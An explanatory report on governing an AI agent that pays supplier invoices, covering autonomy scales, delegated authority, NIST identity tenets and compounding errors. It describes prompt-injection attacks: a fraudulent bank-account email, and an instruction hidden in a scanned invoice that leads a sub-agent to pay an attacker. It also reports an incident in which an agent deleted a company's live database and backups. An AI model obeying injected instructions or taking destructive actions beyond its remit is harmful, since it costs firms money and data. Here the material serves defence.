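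According to PPC Land, the Berkeley group's extra duties for L4 and L5 are emergency shutdown, comprehensive activity logs, and role-based permissions, which give a user or agent only the access that goes with its assigned role. These duties make L4 much more demanding than L3, so a firm that wants to avoid the cost has a reason to describe its agent as L3. The difference between the two levels may be only how often the agent asks a question.

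The manufacturer would be unwise to take the step literally. It needs a log of the agent's changes to the ledger at every level where the agent can make them, at least so that its accountants can close the books. It is more reasonable to reserve emergency shutdown for the higher levels, because at the lower ones the agent mostly waits for a person.

Six levels and four tiers do not correspond exactly. Other organisations use similar numbers for quite different things. PPC Land mentions a five-level scheme, published by Google Cloud in November 2025, that sorts agents by system complexity, which is closer to capability than to autonomy.

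### What the user does at each level

PPC Land describes only the two ends of the Berkeley scale. Its description of L5 matches the top of the scale that Feng and colleagues proposed, so the levels in between probably follow that scale too. Feng and colleagues define each level by the user's role. The examples in the last column apply these roles to the manufacturer.

| Level | User's role | What the user does | A payables agent at this level |
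|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | Plans and directs the work, calling on the agent for help | The clerk matches invoices and has the agent read a faint scan |
| L2 | Collaborator | Shares planning and tasks, and can take over at any time | The clerk handles disputed invoices while the agent handles routine ones |
| L3 | Consultant | Gives preferences and feedback, and can pause the agent | The agent runs the month's payments and asks which suppliers to pay first |
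| L4 | Approver | Clears obstacles and signs off specified actions | The agent pays, but the clerk confirms any new bank account |
| L5 | Observer | Reads the logs and can only switch the agent off | The agent pays everything and the clerk sees a record |

The line between L3 and L4 is the hardest to draw. For example, when writing a research report, an L3 agent asks its user what the report should achieve, while an L4 agent picks a format and asks the user to confirm it. Both agents ask a question, but the L4 user sees a choice already made and so has less reason to think of alternatives. How well people review such choices is a question of human oversight.

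Feng and colleagues think the risks of L5 may outweigh its benefits in most cases. They make exceptions for agents in closed test environments and for tasks so complicated that a user's intervention would make the result worse.

On this scale, a user is whoever makes the initial request, which may be another AI agent. The main agent is therefore the user of the sub-agent that reads scanned invoices. That sub-agent could be rated L1 because it does nothing without an instruction, even if no person is watching the process. A low level shows that the agent is supervised, but a risk officer still has to find out whether the supervisor is a person.

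### The payables agent on the scales

The payables agent, as the manufacturer first set it up, belongs at L4 or L5. If it stops and asks a clerk about an invoice that matches no purchase order, the clerk is an approver and the agent is at L4. If it settles such cases alone, as it did when it paid $18,500 on an invoice for $1,850, the clerk is an observer and the agent is at L5. The Berkeley group's extra duties apply at both levels. The agent would fall in the upper half of the Alliance's scale, so the manufacturer should expect to review it more than once a year.

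If the manufacturer gives the agent read-only access, it can still go through the invoices overnight, but it leaves a list of proposed payments for the clerk to make. Nobody supervises it while it prepares the list, so its autonomy at that task is unchanged under Feng and colleagues' definition. Other scales would rate it much lower. The A0 to A4 scale in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) puts an agent that can only analyse and recommend at A1. Zheng and colleagues put advisory agents at the second of their five levels because people carry out every action. The agent's Alliance tier would probably fall too, since it reflects how much an agent may do without approval. If the Berkeley levels do follow the user's role, a firm could end up building an emergency shutdown for an agent that only proposes payments.

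If the agent could pay again but the clerk had to approve anything over $5,000, the misread invoice would reach the clerk, and a correct payment of $1,850 would go out as before. The clerk would clearly be an approver, so the agent would be at L4, even if the limit were $5 million. On the A0 to A4 scale, it would be at A3 for small payments, which it makes within set bounds, and at A2 for large ones, which wait for approval. The manufacturer's records would be more useful if they showed both levels rather than one, because the clerk's job and the possible loss differ between them.

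The scales also differ in how they rate an agent that can create sub-agents. The manufacturer's agent currently calls two fixed sub-agents, which only read and check. If it could create others and give them access to the bank, the clerk's role would stay the same, so the main agent's level on Feng and colleagues' scale would not change. On the A0 to A4 scale it would rise to A4, the top level, which covers agents that pass bounded authority to subordinates. *Soei* (2026), a proposal for coding agents, uses a scale from L0 to L4 and places sub-agents at L3, below agents that release finished software unattended. The A0 to A4 scale handles this case best, because creating sub-agents adds places where something can go wrong even when the clerk notices no difference. None of the levels specifies which permissions a new sub-agent should receive or whether they may change during a task. Those are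 questions of delegated authority.

### Promotion and demotion

An agent's tier in the Alliance's draft depends partly on its past performance, which can justify moving it up or down. The firm also reviews agents yearly, quarterly or monthly, and more often if they are more autonomous.

Two other proposals from 2026 show in detail how such a rule could work. In *The Digital Apprentice* (2026), an agent holds a separate level for each skill. It cannot promote itself, and a promotion requires evidence of competence at that skill and a recorded decision by a person. Demotion happens automatically when quality drops. The coding levels in *Soei* work similarly, with a separate grade for each class of task. It makes sense for demotion to be easier than promotion, since a mistaken promotion can cost the firm money, while a mistaken demotion takes up some of the clerk's time.

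While the clerk approves payments, some of the agent's mistakes never reach the bank. If the manufacturer counts only the wrong payments that go through, it will overestimate the agent's reliability and may remove the clerk on that basis. The agent's record should therefore include every proposal that the clerk rejected or corrected. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) makes the related recommendation that reliability requirements rise with autonomy, because a person who reviews output before it takes effect can catch mistakes.

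Feng and colleagues propose a test that separates the two contributions. The evaluator first runs the agent without help. If its success rate falls short of a chosen threshold, a user gives approvals, then advice, then more active help, until the agent succeeds often enough. The result is the least user involvement the agent needs to reach the threshold. The manufacturer could run this test on a copy of its ledger before promoting the agent.

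A good average can also hide poor results on difficult work. Suppose the agent has processed 900 simple invoices and 100 that involved partial deliveries or disputed prices. It got 891 of the simple ones and 60 of the difficult ones right, so its overall success rate is 95.1 per cent. A promotion based on that average would let it handle the difficult invoices alone, even though it gets 40 per cent of them wrong.

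*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) offers a way around this. The method groups tasks by complexity and calculates the share of tasks the agent completes in each group. The agent's grade is the most complex group whose tasks it completes from start to finish with acceptable reliability. The paper calls this grade autonomy, although in Feng and colleagues' terms it measures capability. The check that each group is harder than the one below relied on a language model's judgement of task descriptions, so a firm would do better to have its own accountants sort the invoices by complexity.

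Even an error-free record on the right kind of task is limited evidence of reliability. After 200 correct payments in a row, the usual 95 per cent upper bound on the true error rate is still about 1.5 per cent, assuming that the payments are independent and similar. At 1,000 payments a month, that rate would mean about 15 wrong ones.

The record also loses value when the agent changes. Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates, in which an outside body states the highest level at which an agent may operate with a given model, set of tools and environment. A change to any of these can invalidate the certificate, which the developer must then renew. *Soei* lists a model upgrade as a possible trigger for demotion. The Alliance's review intervals are useful for detecting slow deterioration, but if a vendor replaces the model the day after a monthly review, the agent could make several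 hundred payments before the next one. The manufacturer should therefore also review its agent after any change of model or tools.

### One number or several

A single level works reasonably well for deciding how often a firm should review an agent and how much a person should be involved, but badly for deciding what the agent may access, as the read-only agent and the $5 million limit show. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) proposes describing agents along four dimensions instead.

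Autonomy runs from A.0 to A.5 and resembles the scales above. Efficacy is an agent's power to affect its surroundings. Goal complexity runs from a single direct aim, through many sub-goals that the agent has to balance and put in order, to goals that it generates itself. Generality is the range of tasks and fields in which the agent can work. The payables agent would score high on autonomy, fairly low on generality, and somewhere in the middle on goal complexity. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel stress that the same model can have a very different profile with other tools or in another environment.

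Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade an agent's efficacy by combining how much it can change with where it acts, which may be in a simulation, in the real world through human intermediaries, or directly in the physical world. An agent with limited powers over physical objects gets the same grade, E.3, as one with intermediate powers that works through people. The payables agent does not fit this grid because it moves money with no human intermediary and touches no physical object. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel acknowledge that the grid needs refinement and suggest adding speed, scale and reversibility, all of which would help grade the payables agent.

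The grid handles read-only access better than the user-role scale, because the agent's autonomy stays high while its efficacy falls. It could still mislead a firm that gave the agent the lowest grade, E.0, which is for agents that only observe. If the clerk pays whatever is on the agent's list, the agent is affecting the world through the clerk and should have a higher grade.

There are good reasons to keep the description short. Zheng and colleagues warn that reviewers, who include lawyers and risk staff as well as engineers, will apply a complicated framework inconsistently or ignore it. *Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare* (Prakash, Lind and Sisodia, 2026) observes that the four-dimensional profiles still need to be mapped to controls an organisation can implement. A firm also cannot simply add up the grades. The Berkeley group warns, according to PPC Land, that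 new threats can appear when capabilities combine, as when one agent both reads outsiders' email and pays invoices.

The best compromise for a firm the manufacturer's size is probably to assign one autonomy level to each class of task. The firm would record each level in the Govern 1.6 inventory, beside the agent's tools and spending limit, and note which actions it can reverse. It would then use the level to decide how closely to supervise the agent and the other entries to set technical limits.

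The OCC, which supervises national banks in the United States, still uses a single numerical scale in the framework it gave its examiners in November 2026, but the four illustrative tiers combine autonomy with the possible effect on customers and finances. Tier 1 is the most critical, according to Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026). The Alliance's scale runs in the opposite direction, so the same payment agent could have a low number on one scale and a high number on the other.

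## Delegated authority

An autonomy level describes how often a person steps in. The agent's access depends on which logins it holds and who gave them to it. The payables agent needs access to the firm's inbox, purchase orders, ledger and bank. Giving it the clerk's password is faster than opening a separate account for it, but the choice matters a great deal if a payment goes wrong.

Authentication means checking which person or program is making a request, and authorisation means deciding whether to allow it. An agent can use someone else's permissions through delegation or impersonation. In delegation, a principal (the person or organisation the agent works for) gives the agent some of its permissions, and the agent acts under its own name. In impersonation, the agent acts under the principal's name, so the bank or database receiving the request cannot tell the two apart.

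If a clerk gives an agent their password, the bank authenticates the clerk, authorises a payment by the clerk and records that the clerk made it. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, describes this kind of password sharing as a common way to connect agents to data and services. Fisher and Galluzzo object that it leaves a gap in accountability, which matters most where an organisation must be able to prove who carried out a transaction, as in finance. According to *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI*, a FedScoop commentary, a log entry under an employee's account could mean that the employee acted, that an agent acted on the employee's behalf, or that an agent took an unexpected route to finish its task.

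An agent can impersonate an employee without anyone sharing a password. If the employee runs it on their own computer and under their own account, it can do whatever the account can do. NIST accepts that people will keep running agents this way for convenience. It recommends running them inside hardened software that constrains them from the start, or in a sandbox, a closed container where they can execute commands without reaching the rest of the machine.

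### An identity for the agent

NIST wants each agent to have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, with a link to the user or system that operates it. In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026), Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, offers a workable rule for this link. An agent that does a job for the business runs under its own identity, with permissions for that job. An agent that does a task for one person also has its own identity, but each of its requests carries the person's identity too. The agent can then do only what both it and the person are permitted to do, and the logs record both identities.

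Thakker applies the rule to two agents. One sorts support tickets from every customer and belongs to no single employee, so it runs under its own identity. It can read the queue but can change only a ticket's routing and labels. The other changes a company's servers at an engineer's request, so it carries the engineer's identity as well as its own. It may propose a change and run the plan, but applying the change requires a separate permission and the same review as a person's work.

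The payables agent does a job for the business, so it should normally run as itself. But if a warehouse supervisor messages it to ask whether a supplier has been paid, that request should also carry the supervisor's identity. If the supervisor then tells the agent to pay an invoice, the system should refuse, because the agent may make payments but the supervisor may not. Without the supervisor's identity, the payment would go through, and anyone able to message the agent could use it to spend the firm's money.

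### The confused deputy

Security engineers call this failure the confused deputy, in which a program uses its legitimate access on behalf of someone who lacks that access. In the classic example, a compiler (a program that translates source code) had permission to write to a protected directory, where it kept usage statistics. A user told it to save some output under the name of the billing file in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing records. The user could not have changed that file directly. Nobody stole a password, and the compiler stayed within its permissions.

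A language model is easier to confuse than a compiler because it cannot reliably distinguish its operator's instructions from an outsider's text. The fraudulent email about a supplier's new bank account is a confused-deputy attack because it tries to get the agent to make a payment from the firm's account that the sender could not make.

According to Biometric Update, NIST's answer combines four of its ten tenets: delegation, least privilege, policy separation and deterministic access decisions. Each has a different function in the payables example.

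Delegation means that a payment request records on whose behalf the agent is acting. The email's sender is not a principal, so the email cannot add to the agent's permissions. Least privilege, the rule that a system gets only the access its task needs, would let the agent pay the accounts in the supplier file but not edit that file. Policy separation keeps the rule about approved accounts in the bank interface, where a persuasive email cannot change it. A deterministic decision is the same every time for the same request. The interface makes such a decision by comparing the account number with a list, whereas a second model asked to judge whether the email looks genuine could be fooled by the same email.

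These controls depend on one another. If the agent could also edit the supplier file, the attacker could have it replace the supplier's account number and then pay the new account, which the bank interface would find on the approved list.

### The ten tenets

Booth and colleagues published the tenets on 27 October 2026 as the second post in the series that began with *Back to the Future*. The tenets cover agents that work for companies or for individual consumers. According to Biometric Update, they address impersonation, stolen credentials, prompt injection and privilege creep, which is the gradual build-up of permissions that nobody removes. NIST designed the tenets to work together, and some help against several threats, so any grouping by threat is loose.

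| Threat | What the tenets call for | The payables agent |
|---|---|---|
| Impersonation | An identity for each agent, distinct from the people and systems it works for and traceable to whoever launched it | The bank's record shows the agent's name and the finance department that launched it |
| Privilege creep | Minimal access that the organisation can revoke | The agent can pay suppliers but cannot see payroll |
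| Stolen credentials | Temporary access | The agent's pass to the bank expires when the payment run ends |
| Prompt injection | Limits on what an agent may do, kept apart from what it decides to try; deterministic access decisions | The bank interface refuses an account that is not on the list |
| All four | People brought in when the stakes rise; a tamper-evident record that the agent cannot alter | The clerk confirms unusual payments, and the agent cannot edit its own log |

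The rule on temporary access responds to the common use of API keys, which are long passwords for software, and bearer tokens, which are digital passes that work for whoever presents them. These are usually the fastest way to connect an agent to an outside service, but NIST points out that neither proves identity and that firms often leave them unprotected in configuration files and logs. A thief who copies one can use it until somebody cancels it. Newer protocols tie a token to a secret that only the rightful holder has, so a copy is useless to anyone else.

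Thakker separates how long a credential lasts from whether the agent ever holds it, two questions that firms often treat as one. A short lifetime limits how long a stolen credential is useful. A proxy, a program that sits between the agent and the service, adds the credential to each call, so the agent has no credential to leak. He recommends using both short-lived credentials and a proxy.

But a badly built proxy creates new problems. If it attaches the credential to any request the agent makes, the proxy is itself a confused deputy. If it uses one credential for every agent, the logs cannot show which agent made a request. Thakker recommends applying the same rules to the proxy as to anything else with access, including a list of the destinations it may contact. He also warns about storing short-lived tokens next to a refresh token, which can obtain new ones indefinitely and so leaves the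 firm with a long-lived secret.

NIST admits that today's technology falls short of the tenets, and the August post suggests where. One gap is in narrowing authority when one agent passes it to another. The relevant specification is Transaction Tokens, and work on how it could carry permissions along a chain of people and agents is still exploratory. Another gap involves consumer agents, because a shop has little control over the identity of a customer's agent, and work on credentials that link such an agent to its user is at an early stage. NIST also acknowledges that there may be no standard for how often an agent should ask a person for approval.

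These gaps should not delay the manufacturer much. NIST states that firms can already issue short-lived, tightly limited tokens that are valid for only one service, and the payables agent works inside a company that controls all its accounts. The standards question is harder for agents that deal with strangers. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports Galluzzo's remark that standards are normally much more mature by the time his group starts this kind of project. Most commenters wanted to adapt existing standards, while others wanted to replace them.

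*Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the page for the project behind the tenets, invites feedback on a rolling basis. The details may therefore change before NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) publishes its practice guide.

### How authority should narrow

The tenets apply to each agent separately, but the payables agent passes work to two others. A delegation chain is the line from a person through one or more agents to the action taken. For each link, the safe rule is that a sub-agent's authority should be at most the intersection of its parent's authority and what the subtask needs:

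A(sub-agent) ⊆ A(parent) ∩ N(subtask)

Here A is the set of things an agent may do, N is the set of things the subtask requires, and ∩ gives what is in both sets. For numerical limits, the lower number applies. If the parent may pay up to $20,000 and the subtask needs $5,000, the sub-agent may pay up to $5,000. Likewise, a sub-agent's permission should expire no later than its parent's.

No agent in the chain can therefore have more authority than the principal at the top, however long the chain becomes. The first agent's permissions lie within the principal's, the second agent's lie within the first's, and so on down the chain.

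Suppose the manufacturer's finance department can do everything in the first column below. It gives the main agent the authority needed to pay suppliers, and the main agent gives each sub-agent the part of that authority it needs.

| Permission | Finance department | Main agent | Invoice reader | Supplier checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read invoices | All | All | One invoice | None |
| Read purchase orders | Yes | Yes | No | No |
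| Read the supplier file | All | All | No | One supplier |
| Edit the supplier file | Yes | No | No | No |
| Write to the ledger | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Pay approved suppliers | Up to $50,000 | Up to $20,000 | No | No |
| Run payroll | Yes | No | No | No |

If the supplier checker finds an outdated address, the rule does not let it make the correction. Doing so would require permission to edit the supplier file, which the main agent does not have and so cannot pass on. The finance department does have that permission, so the correction has to go back to a person there. This extra step is a minor inconvenience when an address changes, but it is very useful when the change is to a bank account number.

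If an attacker hides an instruction in a scanned invoice and the invoice reader follows it, the reader still cannot pay anyone or change an account, because it has no access to the bank or the supplier file. At worst, it can return false figures to the main agent, which may then act on them with its own, wider permissions. The narrowing rule limits what a sub-agent can do directly, but not how far other agents rely on it.

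The rule also depends on who decides what a subtask needs. If the main agent's model writes the list each time, a deceived model could list everything, and the sub-agent would receive all of its parent's authority. The intersection would still keep the sub-agent from editing the supplier file or running payroll. The manufacturer can instead write both lists in advance, because the payables agent always calls the same two sub-agents for the same two jobs.

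A sub-agent that serves several parents needs more care. If the payroll system also used the supplier checker, for instance to look up contractors, the checker would need access to both sets of records. Each request should then carry the identity of the agent that made it, so that the checker uses only the permissions for that request. Otherwise the payables agent could see contractors' pay by asking the checker for it.

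### What a shared credential does

Firms often skip this and give every agent in a system the same key. In the payables example, an invoice reader with the main agent's key could read all the invoices, purchase orders and supplier records, write to the ledger, and pay up to $20,000. With the finance department's own login, it could do everything in the first column, including editing the supplier file and running payroll, which is more than the manufacturer meant even the main agent to do.

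The hidden instruction in the scanned invoice would also be far more dangerous. The invoice reader could add the attacker's account number to the supplier file and then pay up to $50,000 to it. The payment would pass the check at the bank interface because the account would be on the list, and the log would attribute it to the finance department.

The narrowing rule therefore holds only as long as each agent has a separate credential and cannot pick up another one elsewhere. NIST warns that an agent with strictly limited permissions may still gain more access by exploiting a vulnerability or finding a forgotten credential. If someone left the finance department's key in a configuration file that the invoice reader can open, the restrictions in the table above would offer little protection, so the first practical step for many firms is to search their files for old keys.

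Separate credentials also let an organisation stop one agent without stopping the rest. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026), an industry paper, aims for a system in which an organisation can isolate a compromised agent, revoke its access within operational limits, and trace every action to a particular agent through audit trails. If a firm's agents all share one key, revoking it cuts off every agent, which makes people slower to do it.

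### Permissions that change during a task

The Berkeley group recommends role-based permissions for agents at its two highest autonomy levels. The Stanford post objects that these permissions assume a fixed scope, but an agent's scope changes during a task.

The payables agent can easily run into this. It might open an invoice for a partial delivery and find that it needs the warehouse's receiving records, which nobody thought to include in its role. The agent then has to stop or guess. If the manufacturer widens the role to include everything the agent might ever need, the role no longer limits much. NIST had seen the same difficulty by February. Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* reports that the agency asked whether authorisation policies should adapt in real time, since an agent's behaviour may change as it gathers information.

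A firm can best answer the objection by checking each action as the agent attempts it. For example, the warehouse system could let the agent read a receiving record if an open invoice in its queue refers to that delivery. The records the agent may read would change with every invoice, but the rule would stay the same and a person could inspect it beforehand. NIST describes standards that support this approach. Rich Authorization Requests let software request permission for one specific action, such as a payment of a given amount to a given account. AuthZEN gives applications a common way to request these decisions from an outside service.

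Checking each action still requires someone to foresee the kinds of access the agent will need. Where no rule applies, the safe default is to refuse and ask a person, but NIST warns that frequent requests lead to consent fatigue, in which users click "allow" just to keep the work moving. It compares this to an attack in which criminals send someone login prompts until the person approves one. One partial remedy is a "flight plan", a set of actions that the user approves together before the agent starts.

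A check on single actions can also miss a pattern. The main agent may pay up to $20,000 at a time, so it could pay a $60,000 invoice in three instalments and pass the check each time. To prevent this, the bank interface would need to keep a running total for each invoice. Like most rules in this area, this one is easy to write once someone has thought of it.

Letting the rules adapt is riskier. If a model decided during a task whether the agent should have more access, an attacker who could manipulate the agent might well manipulate that model too, and the decision would no longer be deterministic. The FedScoop commentary proposes only reducing or revoking an agent's privileges when its behaviour changes materially. The same logic supports demoting an agent automatically but leaving its promotion to a human. The proposal depends on monitoring to detect the change in behaviour.

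An agent that lacks access may also try to get it from its user. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools, has a feature called elicitation that lets an agent request more information partway through a task. NIST considers this useful for keeping an agent on track, but warns that an agent could also use it to ask for the user's password. If a clerk typed one in during a payment run, the agent would be impersonating the clerk instead of acting under delegated authority. The MCP specification contains a warning against using the feature for sensitive information.

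The Stanford objection therefore holds for roles that a firm writes once and never updates. It is much weaker against permissions in general, because a rule can refer to the current task. The manufacturer would benefit from keeping the role as an outer limit and checking individual actions within it.

### A payment the agent may make but should not

None of these controls would have stopped the $18,500 payment on an invoice for $1,850. The agent used its own identity, so authentication succeeded. The supplier was on the approved list, the account number was correct, and the amount was below $20,000, so authorisation succeeded too. The invoice reader had access only to this invoice, but misread it. The log recorded all this accurately, but the firm was still short $16,650 until the supplier returned it.

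Permissions determine who may do what, but they are a poor test of whether an action is correct. An agent needs permission to pay $18,500 when a supplier is owed that much, and the same permission lets it pay that amount by mistake. Thakker similarly observes that neither short-lived credentials nor a proxy can stop a hijacked agent from misusing access it legitimately has. The bank cannot tell a mistaken payment to an approved supplier from a malicious one.

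The bank interface could have caught this payment by requiring the amount to match the purchase order exactly, since $18,500 does not match $18,600. But suppliers add freight charges and deliver partial orders, so this rule would also block many correct payments and send them to the clerk. A limit for each supplier would work better. If this supplier had never charged more than $3,000, a limit of $4,000 would have stopped the payment and caused little trouble otherwise. That limit would not catch an invoice for $1,850 misread as $1,350. For errors of that size, the firm needs a second reading of the invoice, which is a check on the data rather than a limit on authority.

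Real incidents often involve both problems. IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* describes a May incident at PocketOS, which provides software to automotive businesses. When a credential mismatch interrupted an agent's routine work, the agent deleted the company's live database and its backups. The chief executive claimed that the agent could bypass guardrails because it had blanket permission to run deletion commands without a user's confirmation.

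If that account is right, least privilege would have prevented most of the damage, since a routine task very rarely needs the power to delete backups. PocketOS gave its agent too much authority, whereas the manufacturer lost money even though its agent's authority was reasonable. A firm that investigates an incident should find out whether the agent had too much authority or made a mistake within reasonable limits, because cutting permissions after a misread invoice would mainly stop the agent from doing its job.

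Companies that sell identity checks have begun to treat the second problem as one of intent. According to Biometric Update's report on traceable evidence, Dominic Forrest, the chief technology officer of iProov, is concerned about agents that can show a valid login when nobody has verified what the user specifically wanted. Verifying intent makes sense when a person asks an agent to buy a particular flight. It helps less with the payables agent, because the firm clearly intended to pay what it owed and the agent got the amount wrong.

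### Who answers for the payment

Under impersonation, the record attributes the action to the clerk, who may not have known about it. This is unfair to the clerk and makes it harder for the firm to find the fault. Each proposal improves on this, but they differ in whom they hold answerable.

NIST's tenets make an agent traceable to whoever launched it, which for the payables agent is the finance department. Thakker's rule adds the person who made the request, if there is one. Both establish whose authority the agent was using, but not who was at fault for the error. If an outside vendor's invoice reader misread the figure, the record would still lead to the finance department.

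The Berkeley group spreads duties across model developers, vendors, buyers and users. This fits the misread invoice better, because the vendor should have tested its software on faint scans and the manufacturer should have asked about the results. But it may let each of the four blame the other three, as the group admits.

The Cloud Security Alliance's draft provides for an oversight boundary and an accountability register. For the manufacturer, a useful boundary would mark which decisions the agent must leave to a person, such as approving any payment above a supplier's usual range. The register would be most useful if it listed every link in the delegation chain, naming who granted the permission and stating why and when it expires. The invoice reader should have its own entry, because otherwise nobody inside the firm would be responsible for its accuracy.

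The law provides only part of an answer. According to Biometric Update, Judie Rinearson, a payments lawyer at K&L Gates, told a conference panel that people's current protections against fraudulent online purchases by agents come from credit card regulations. A manufacturer that pays its suppliers by bank transfer probably cannot rely on those protections. The law on delegation is long established, but it developed around human representatives such as estate agents. In a dispute, evidence about the transaction is compared with the relevant laws and policies, so a firm that can produce the permission it granted and a log that nobody could have altered will be in a better position than one that has only the clerk's login.

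The manufacturer's register should name someone who can change the agent's permissions. The clerk sees the payments every day but cannot lower a supplier's limit or replace the invoice reader. The head of finance can do both, and also decided that the agent could pay invoices without asking.

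## Compounding errors and irreversible actions

One misread figure spoiled the whole payment because every later step relied on it. A simple formula shows how quickly the chance of such a failure grows as tasks get longer.

### The basic formula

Suppose a task has n steps and each one succeeds with probability p. If the steps are independent and any failure causes the task to fail, the whole task succeeds with probability p^n.

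If a task has 100 independent steps that must all succeed, an agent with a 99 per cent success rate at each step will complete the task about 37 per cent of the time (0.99^100). To complete 95 per cent of such tasks, the agent would need a success rate of about 99.95 per cent per step, or roughly one error in 2,000 steps.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
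| 99% | 90% | 37% | Under 0.01% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Cutting the error rate by a factor of ten lets the agent handle tasks ten times as long with about the same chance of success. Making the task shorter works equally well, and is often easier for a firm than improving a model. The manufacturer could ask its regular suppliers to submit invoices through a web form, so the agent would no longer have to read their scans.

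A vendor's claim of 99 per cent accuracy per step means little unless the vendor defines a step. Reading an invoice could count as one step or as three (supplier, amount, due date), and the same agent would have a different per-step accuracy in each case.

### Recovery

The formula holds only if nobody fixes mistakes. If the system catches and repairs a share r of its errors, the effective success rate per step rises to 1 − (1 − p)(1 − r). If p is 99 per cent and r is 90 per cent, the effective rate is 99.9 per cent, and the chance of finishing 100 steps rises from 37 to about 90 per cent without any improvement in the underlying model.

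Whether an agent can recover from a mistake depends mostly on whether its environment reveals the mistake. A coding agent that writes a faulty function can run the tests and see them fail. The payables agent gets no such signal when it misreads an invoice total as $18,500, because that is a plausible amount.

Retries also have to be harmless, and retrying a payment may not be. If the bank interface accepts a transfer and then times out before confirming it, the agent could assume the transfer failed and pay again. The manufacturer can prevent this by giving each approved payment a unique reference and having the interface refuse any reference it has already used.

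*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) therefore adds recoverability to the qualities testers should measure in agents that act on outside systems or retain memory. Its measures include how long a firm takes to detect and repair a failure, and whether undoing the damage breaks something else. A firm that tracks these can estimate r from its own records instead of relying on an optimistic guess.

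### Errors that come in clusters

Real errors are not independent, and this affects the formula in both directions.

Suppose an agent makes no errors on half of its 100-step tasks and succeeds at 98 per cent of steps on the other half, for an average of 99 per cent per step. It completes all of the first half and about 13 per cent of the second, or about 57 per cent overall. With p = 0.99 and n = 100, p^n gives only about 37 per cent. Whenever errors are concentrated in some tasks like this, more runs finish without an error than p^n suggests.

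Clustered errors are harder to recover from, though. If the invoice reader misreads a faint scan, a retry with the same model will probably misread it again and may well return the same wrong figure. If that lowers the repair rate from 90 to 50 per cent, success over 100 steps falls from 90 to about 61 per cent.

Correlated errors also make bad months worse. If a supplier redesigns its invoices and the agent reading them starts mistaking the order number for the total, the firm makes forty wrong payments close together instead of a few scattered through the year, and more if other agents reuse the figures.

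Testers can also misestimate p by counting one error several times. The misreading made the match and the ledger entry wrong too, so averaging over every step would count three errors, even though the task had already failed at the first. It is better to measure each step on correct input and to test whole runs separately.

### What the measurements show

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes the best-known measurements of how agents perform on longer tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced its main metric, the 50 per cent time horizon, which is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. METR measures task length by how long skilled people take, then has AI models attempt the same tasks and estimates how their success rate falls as task length increases. An 80 per cent horizon uses a stricter threshold,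 so it is always shorter.

The blog post METR published with its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) observed that agents seemed to struggle more with stringing together long sequences of actions than with the skills for single steps. That fits the formula p^n for the chance of completing n independent steps that each succeed with probability p. If the number of steps grows in proportion to the time a human needs for the task, the formula also predicts that the 50 per cent horizon should be about 3.1 times the 80 per cent horizon, whatever the value of p.

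The measured gap between the 50 and 80 per cent time horizons is wider. METR's February 2026 estimates for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 were 14.5 hours at 50 per cent success and just over one hour at 80 per cent, a ratio of about 14. In March, METR lowered its figures for recent models by up to 20 per cent, far too little to close the gap. For the later Claude Mythos Preview, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives a 50 per cent horizon of at least 16 hours, the longest that its tasks can reliably measure. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts the same model's 80 per cent horizon at about 4 hours, so the ratio is at least 4.

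OpenAI's internal figures show the same pattern. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on the company's November data, reports that its agents succeeded unaided on 46 per cent of research tasks of two to four hours and 35 per cent of those of four to eight hours. Under p^n, doubling the length squares the success rate, so the agents should have succeeded on only about 21 per cent of the longer tasks.

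The formula therefore underestimates success on long tasks when a firm extrapolates from short ones, and overestimates it in the other direction. From 46 per cent at around three hours, p^n predicts about 93 per cent at 16 minutes. But Naam calculates that OpenAI's agents reach only 80 per cent at that length, after adjusting upwards for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. For Google's internal work, he calculates that agents reach 80 per cent at about 9 minutes. The error on short tasks matters more to the manufacturer, since an invoice takes a clerk a few minutes.

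METR updated its measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of such tasks doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

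There are several reasons not to read this as permission to leave an agent alone with a bank account for a week.

- METR had to estimate how long people would take on the newly added long tasks, whereas people had actually completed the tasks in the original set.
- Progress is strongest where software can check the answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff did not find a single AI-designed evaluation useful.
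- Equal multiples of time are not equal steps in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.
- Results vary greatly with the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 per cent of the tasks that involved monitoring model training, but at 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to run and serve models.

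Epoch AI, a research organisation, tried six models on its own staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch AI sets for employees. The horizons are good evidence that length matters and that p^n is only a rough guide to how much. But none of these sources measured invoice processing, so the manufacturer will have to measure its own agent on its own invoices.

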